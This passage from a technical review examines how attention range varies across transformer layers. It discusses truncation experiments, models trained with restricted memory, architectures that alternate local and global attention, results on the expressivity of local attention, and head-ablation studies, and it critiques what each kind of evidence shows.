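Knowing that data are hierarchical isn't enough to predict a model's attention. The bracket language is hierarchical, but a model can handle it with a flat attention map or with concentrated maps like those Wei found for arithmetic expressions. Even on Garnier-Brun and colleagues' tree, the order across layers was clear for one training task but obscure for another. So the lack of a local-to-global gradient isn't evidence that a model has missed the structure.

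Inferring learned structure from attention is sounder when the structure comes from an independent source and distance can't explain the match. ESM-1b meets this standard reasonably well, because its attention identifies contacts in thousands of proteins and the match holds when the distance between the contacting residues changes. This justifies concluding that the model has learned about contacts. As the copying models show, it doesn't settle whether the model's predictions depend on the heads that identify them.

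Researchers don't know the structure of ordinary text with the same certainty. They can compare attention with a parser's output, but parsers make mistakes and linguists disagree about how to draw the trees. Researchers also have no setting like k that removes the links between paragraphs while leaving every sentence as likely as before. Shuffling the sentences comes closest, but it also breaks links between neighboring sentences. Without an exact algorithm for predicting English, nobody can check whether a model's probabilities match those of a reader who uses the hierarchy fully.

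An explanation without hierarchy may often work almost as well. Cagnetta and colleagues cite experiments in which the training data fitted both a hierarchical grammar and a simpler rule, and transformers did not consistently prefer the hierarchy. Many English sentences are probably ambiguous in this way, because the grammatically relevant word is often the adjacent one. Photographs are even harder to use for such tests, because there is no agreed list of parts and levels to compare with a vision transformer's layers.

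## Tests that intervene on attention range

Attention can match a known structure even if the model's predictions don't depend on the match. To find out whether a model needs distant tokens, and in which layers, researchers have to restrict the model's access to them. They can shorten the text, limit how far some layers can attend, or disable particular heads.

### Cutting the text short

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind tested the idea that the first 10 to 20 percent of a language model's layers mostly process nearby text, and that later layers bring in information from more than about 10 tokens back. They ran a model on arbitrary passages from a large text collection and recorded the residual stream at a token after each layer. Then they ran the model again on only that token and the few before it. If a layer's vector depends only on nearby text, it should be the same in both runs.

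They subtracted the average vector over all tokens from each of the two vectors, then compared the results by cosine similarity. Without the subtraction, a direction that every token shares would make any two vectors look alike. As a rough guide, a similarity of 0.9 means that the vectors share 0.9², or 81 percent, of their content.

When only the last five tokens were kept, similarity was clearly higher in the early layers. It fell gradually over about the first ten layers, then leveled off and rose slightly in the last layer. Similarity was below 1 even in the first layer, and keeping ten tokens usually didn't bring it close to 1. The early layers were therefore already using some information from further back, and the researchers described the specialization as soft.

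They also tested whether early vectors change little under any truncation simply because each layer adds only a little to the residual stream, so the token's own vector still dominates. When they kept only the token itself and the marker that begins the text, similarity was much lower than with five tokens, even after the first layer. That layer had therefore already added a good deal from the token's neighbors.

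There were many exceptions, with punctuation marks changing the most and common words such as "of" and "the" also changing more than other words. The researchers suggested that the model has to join a word fragment to its neighbors before the fragment means anything, but can start collecting information about a clause at a comma right away. Some of the exceptions may be artifacts of cutting the text, which can turn an ordinary period into an early one. That period may then become an attention sink, and its vector changes drastically regardless of what the deleted text said.

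A reader objected that the curves for five and ten tokens fall almost together. If information from tokens 6 to 10 back entered in earlier layers than information from more distant tokens, the five-token curve should fall first. Both curves also drop mostly in the early layers, which suggests that information from more than ten tokens back enters mainly there, the opposite of the claim. One of the researchers replied that five and ten tokens back are both short range, typically within the same sentence. The claim was that early layers attend less to tokens 100 back, and parallel curves are consistent with that. The reader then asked why the plot didn't include longer truncations.

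The objection to these curves seems right. A vector after layer 10 contains whatever layers 1 to 10 added, so low similarity there doesn't mean that layer 10 attended to distant tokens. The slope of the curve is more informative, although later layers can also amplify a small difference that arose earlier. Later vectors depended more on distant text, which supports the information claim, but the study gives little evidence about which layers brought in that information. Comparing runs that keep 20, 50, 100 and 200 tokens would be a better test. If range grows with depth, the curves for longer contexts should start to fall at later layers than those for shorter contexts.

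### Restricting range during training

Rae and Razavi (2020), in *Do Transformers Need Deep Long-Range Memory?*, trained models with long-range attention only in chosen layers. They used Transformer-XL, which reads text in segments and keeps the vectors of earlier segments as a memory. Normally every layer has a memory of 2,304 positions in training and 6,000 in testing. They cut it to 128 positions in some layers without changing the rest of the model or its number of parameters. Each query could also attend to earlier positions in its own segment of 384, so a "short-range" layer still reached between 128 and 511 positions back.

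These are the results for an 18-layer model that predicts words in Wikipedia articles:

| Layers with a long memory | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| All 18 | 18.3 |
| 3, evenly spaced | 18.4 |
| The last 3 | 18.6 |
| The first 3 | 20.1 |

A sixth of the long memories worked almost as well as the full set, unless they were all in the lowest layers. A 24-layer character-level model behaved similarly. Its error was 0.992 bits per character with four evenly spaced long memories and 0.985 with all 24. Twelve matched the full set when they were evenly spaced or in the upper half of the layers, but twelve in the lower half did worse than a single one in the last layer.

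Rae and Razavi suggest that a model has to build up local context before it can use distant text. For example, it has to assemble characters into a name before it can usefully search thousands of characters back for an earlier mention of it. The learned attention spans described earlier were also short in the lowest layers, but they may have stayed short by default. Rae and Razavi avoid that problem by setting the ranges themselves.

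The results support a limited version of the function claim, that a model needs some long-range attention above its bottom layers. They don't support a steady increase in range with depth, because spacing the long memories evenly, which puts some short-range layers above long-range ones, worked as well as putting them at the end, or slightly better. Putting four long memories in the middle of the character model was worse than either arrangement, at 1.01 bits, so it seems to matter that some of the long-range layers are near the top. Long-range attention in the layers between them makes little difference.

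More range can even increase error. Rae and Razavi kept four evenly spaced long memories and varied the short memory in the other 20 layers from 32 to 2,048 characters. Error was lowest at around 512 characters, where it was 0.974 bits, less than that of the model with long memories in every layer. They were unable to repeat the runs with different random seeds, so small differences, such as 18.4 against 18.6, may be due to chance, though the gap between 18.4 and 20.1 is much less likely to be.

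*Longformer* includes a more direct test of a gradual increase. Its small character-level models had a different attention window in each layer:

| Window size from bottom to top | Error in bits per character |
|---|---|
| Increasing from 32 to 512 | 1.21 |
| 230 in every layer | 1.23 |
| Decreasing from 512 to 32 | 1.24 |

The fixed window is the average of the window sizes in the other two models, so the windows add up to about the same total in all three, and information can travel about equally far through the layers. Unless the difference in performance is noise, it must come from the order of the windows. The model with increasing windows did best, as the function claim predicts. But the best and worst models differ by only about 2 percent in perplexity per character, and they had completed just the first phase of training. The comparison also leaves out an alternating arrangement.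 The increasing model might have done best because it had wide windows near the top, not because the windows grew step by step.

### Models that alternate local and global layers

Several recent language models alternate between local and global attention layers. Google's Gemma 3 has five local layers for every global one (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025), and Gemma 4 keeps this ratio in all but its smallest model (*Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). The 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 has 50 local and 10 global layers, according to *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026). *ZGCM-1* (2026), *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describe similar designs.

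| Model | Local layers per global layer | Window in local layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 5 | 1,024 tokens |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5 | 1,024 |
| ZGCM-1 | 5, plus two extra local layers at the end | 128 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3 | 2,048 |
| Beam | 5 | 512 |

In ZGCM-1, the global layers are layers 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 of 32. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists the same five for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which also ends with local layers. Attention distance can't rise steadily with depth in such a model when the input is long. The last layer of ZGCM-1 can attend only about 128 tokens back, while layer 6 can attend to the entire text. A plot of attention range by layer would have five peaks, with spacing set by the designers.

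The designers chose this layout mainly to save memory. A model that generates text must store the keys and values of earlier tokens, but a local layer needs only those in its window. In a 2-billion-parameter test model with 32,000 tokens of input, the Gemma team found that the stored keys and values added 60 percent to memory use when every layer was global. With three local layers per global one and a window of 1,024 tokens, they added less than 15 percent. Perplexity hardly changed with the ratio of local to global layers, even at seven to one.

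Perplexity is a forgiving test, though, because nearby text is enough to predict most tokens. *INTRA* (2026) tested retrieval as well. It modified LLaMA-3.1-8B so that 28 of its 32 layers had only local windows and sinks, and varied the other four. The test was to find a short fact hidden in a long text:

| Attention in the four selected layers | Average retrieval score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
| Local windows | 0.028 |
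| Selected blocks from the whole text | 0.923 |
| Ordinary global attention | 1.000 |

Four global layers were enough for perfect retrieval, and without them the model failed almost completely. Widening the windows to 4,096 tokens in all 32 layers was not an adequate replacement, since the model then scored 1.000 on texts of 4,000 tokens but 0.111 on texts of 32,000. In theory, information can travel about 131,000 tokens through these layers, so multiplying the number of layers by the window size again greatly overstates the range a model can use.

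A layer with a global mask can still attend fairly locally. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) examined models that combine a few full-attention layers with recurrent layers, which compress earlier text into a running summary. The full-attention layers in these models put more of their attention weight on the most recent tokens than full-attention layers in ordinary models do. The paper found no noticeable difference, across various measures, between ordinary models and models that combine full attention with sliding windows.

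### Where to put the global layers

The technical reports for Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 justify the ratio of local to global layers but not their placement. An earlier paper, *Zebra* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2023), put the global layer first in each group of three, so the global layers in a 12-layer model were 1, 4, 7 and 10. Perplexity stayed close to that of an all-global model at training lengths of 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 tokens, while an all-local model fell behind on long texts. So a global bottom layer does no great harm if there are other global layers higher up. Song and colleagues didn't compare this layout with one that starts with a local layer.

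Bae, Acun and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, varied the placement systematically. Their local component was Mamba, a type of recurrent layer that responds mostly to recent tokens. They trained models with about a billion parameters and 13 layers, 12 of them Mamba layers and one an ordinary attention layer, and moved the attention layer up and down:

| Position of the attention layer | Prediction loss |
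|---|---|
| No attention layer | 2.758 |
| 1 | 2.771 |
| 2 | 2.754 |
| 3 | 2.748 |
| 4 | 2.742 |
| 7 | 2.741 |
| 9 | 2.740 |
| 11 | 2.741 |
| 12 | 2.746 |

Attention in the first layer was worse than no attention. From layer 4 to layer 11, its position made almost no difference, and at layer 12 the loss was slightly higher again. Placing attention in the first layer also hurt models with more attention layers. Models with attention in layers 3, 7 and 11 had a loss of 2.733, and moving the first of these to layer 1 raised it to 2.750. This looks like a threshold near the bottom followed by a plateau, which agrees well with Rae and Razavi's results from five years earlier on a quite different model.

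Bae and colleagues' explanation is that early attention layers attend almost evenly to everything. This was true of the first layers in an ordinary transformer of the same size and of an attention layer at the front of a hybrid. Such attention has a long range by any distance measure, but it adds little more than an average of the text. The broad attention in the first layers of GPT-2 and BERT may therefore reflect capacity that the model can't yet use well rather than an early need for distant text.

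They also trained a 12-layer model in which every layer contained both Mamba and attention and learned how much weight to give each. Mamba's weight was highest in the first layer, and attention's was highest in layers 6 and 7. Oskin found retrieval heads at roughly the same relative depth in Mistral-7B. However, Mamba's running summary can carry some information from far back, so its layers aren't equivalent to attention with a strict window.

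### What local attention adds

Restricting some heads to nearby tokens can speed up a transformer. Li and Cotterell (2026), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, prove that it can also add abilities, even though global attention can already attend to any token, including the previous one. Their models have limited numerical precision and no positional encoding, and have to decide whether a string of letters follows a rule. A local head with a window of one attends only to the previous token.

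| Rule | Local heads only | Global heads only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last letter is a | Yes | No | Yes |
| The first letter is a | No | Yes | Yes |
| Somewhere, a comes directly before b | No | No | Yes |
| Brackets balance, nested at most two deep | No | No | No |

With a fixed number of layers, local heads receive information only from the end of a string, so they miss the first letter if the string is long. Global heads can detect that an a came before a b, but they can't single out the immediately preceding position. A larger local window is weaker than a window of one because it shows that a letter occurred among the last few, but not exactly where. Adding layers doesn't remove these limits for strings of every length. But a model with a window of one may need several layers to match a single layer with a larger window, and suitable positional encodings can remove the larger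 window's disadvantage.

Li and Cotterell trained models on strings of up to 40 letters and tested them on strings of up to 500. Without positional encoding, the results matched the proofs. They also trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on a small collection of Wikipedia text. Replacing half the heads with previous-token heads lowered perplexity by 11.5 to 69.7, depending on the positional encoding. Li and Cotterell warn that larger models or more data could change this result, and with gaps this large, they probably would.

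The theory explains why a model benefits from some short-range attention, but not why it should come in the early layers. The combined models have local and global heads side by side, and the proofs don't require local heads to be concentrated early.

Yang (2026), in *Post-Boundary Bridge*, asked what local layers should do when there are global layers to carry information over long distances. One option is an ordinary sliding window of 128 tokens, which can relay information further back with every layer. The alternative divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens. Each token attends to the earlier tokens in its own block, and tokens in the first half of a block also attend to the last 64 tokens of the block before. This "bridge" reaches less far than the sliding window and uses about a quarter fewer attention scores. Yang trained 20-layer models with about 200 million parameters and tested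 whether they could pick out a token from earlier in the text among four candidates:

| Layers | Perplexity | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 global | 21.52 | 69.8% |
| 20 sliding-window | 23.31 | 54.3% |
| 20 bridge | 24.05 | 46.8% |
| 15 sliding-window, 5 global | 21.29 | 76.5% |
| 15 bridge, 5 global | 21.27 | 81.3% |

The sliding window did better than the bridge when each was used on its own. When combined with global layers, the bridge had about the same perplexity as the sliding window and better retrieval, presumably because the local layers no longer had to relay information over long distances. So how much range a layer needs depends on what the other layers can do. Both mixed models also beat the all-global one, and a second pair of training runs confirmed this for the bridge.

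Yang's models also show that a model with local layers can still use distant text. Shortening the context from about 8,000 tokens to 128 raised the prediction loss by 0.20 in both mixed models and by 0.21 in the all-global one, which is a 22 to 24 percent increase in perplexity. The mixed models, with five global layers, therefore benefited from distant text nearly as much as the all-global model did with twenty.

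### Disabling heads by range

These models were all trained with their restrictions in place, so they could adapt to them. Disabling heads in a trained model tests what that model relies on. Jeon and Ham did this with LLaDA-8B, which generates text by filling in masked tokens over several steps. They wrote documents with masked words in the middle and the evidence for those words at varying distances on both sides. The model's accuracy fell as the evidence moved further away.

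They then zeroed the outputs of either the quarter of heads in each layer with the longest mean attention distance or the quarter with the shortest. Zeroing the long-range heads did considerably more damage, and the difference grew with the distance to the evidence. This is good evidence that a head's attention distance is related to its function. The same number of heads was zeroed in every layer, so the result can't be due to long-range heads being in more important layers. In the V-JEPA experiments, by contrast, disabling the most local heads was very harmful, but the task there was recognizing actions in video, which doesn't depend on evidence at a chosen distance.

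Jeon and Ham's distance formula doesn't exclude attention sinks, so some of their long-range heads may be mostly inactive. If so, the average understates how much the others matter, because removing inactive heads changes little. Setting outputs to zero may also give later layers inputs they never received in training. Replacing each output with its average, as the V-JEPA study did, is less disruptive.

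Disabling the long-range heads in one layer at a time caused much more damage in some layers than in others. The opposite intervention strengthened what the long-range heads contribute beyond the local heads in the same layer. In the quarter of layers most sensitive to disabling, this raised LLaDA's score on a long-context test from 26.2 to 29.5. In the least sensitive quarter, it lowered the score to 23.4. Strengthening local heads instead gave a score of 26.0. Long-range heads thus matter much more in some layers than in others, and neither a layer's average range nor its depth alone would show this. In Llama-3.2-3B, which generates text in order, the gains were smaller and less consistent.

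### A change in range that came with a gain

*Prism Transformer* changed attention range as a side effect of varying the number of heads per layer. In its smallest comparison, the standard 12-layer model has 12 heads per layer, each working with vectors of 64 numbers. The Prism version has 3 heads in the first two layers, then 6, then 8, and 12 in the upper half. The heads in each layer still divide 768 numbers among them, so in a layer with 3 heads, each gets 256. The parameter count and the amount of computation stay the same.

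Attention distance became shorter in the early layers and longer in the middle ones, and hardly changed at the end. Prediction loss fell slightly at all three model sizes, averaged over three training runs each:

| Parameters | Standard | Prism |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 3.375 | 3.360 |
| 354 million | 2.994 | 2.987 |
| 757 million | 2.811 | 2.802 |

At the smallest size, perplexity drops from about 29.2 to 28.8. The gains are larger than the variation between runs, and they may come from a steeper local-to-global gradient. The paper offers a similar explanation but calls it interpretive.

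The experiment changed the width of the heads, which both shortened the attention range and lowered the loss. Wider heads can compare tokens in more detail and pass on more varied information from each one. Either could lower the loss, and the change in range might be a side effect. The paper's tests of other head schedules don't distinguish between these possibilities. Among otherwise similar schedules, those starting with 6, 4 and 3 heads lowered the loss by 0.007, 0.009 and 0.012 respectively, so wider early heads were better, but the paper doesn't report attention distances for these schedules. It also doesn't test models with wide heads in every layer or only at the top, so the gain could come from having wide heads anywhere.

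The change in range itself is open to question, because the distance formula includes the first token. The scored queries are about 768 tokens from the start on average. If the early layers moved 10 percent of their weight from the first token to nearby ones, their mean distance would fall by almost 77 tokens, even with no change in how they attend to the rest of the text.

A direct test would keep the standard model's heads 64 dimensions wide and limit its early layers to the shorter range the Prism model learned. If the loss fell by the same amount, the shorter range would probably explain the gain. Otherwise, head width would be the better explanation.
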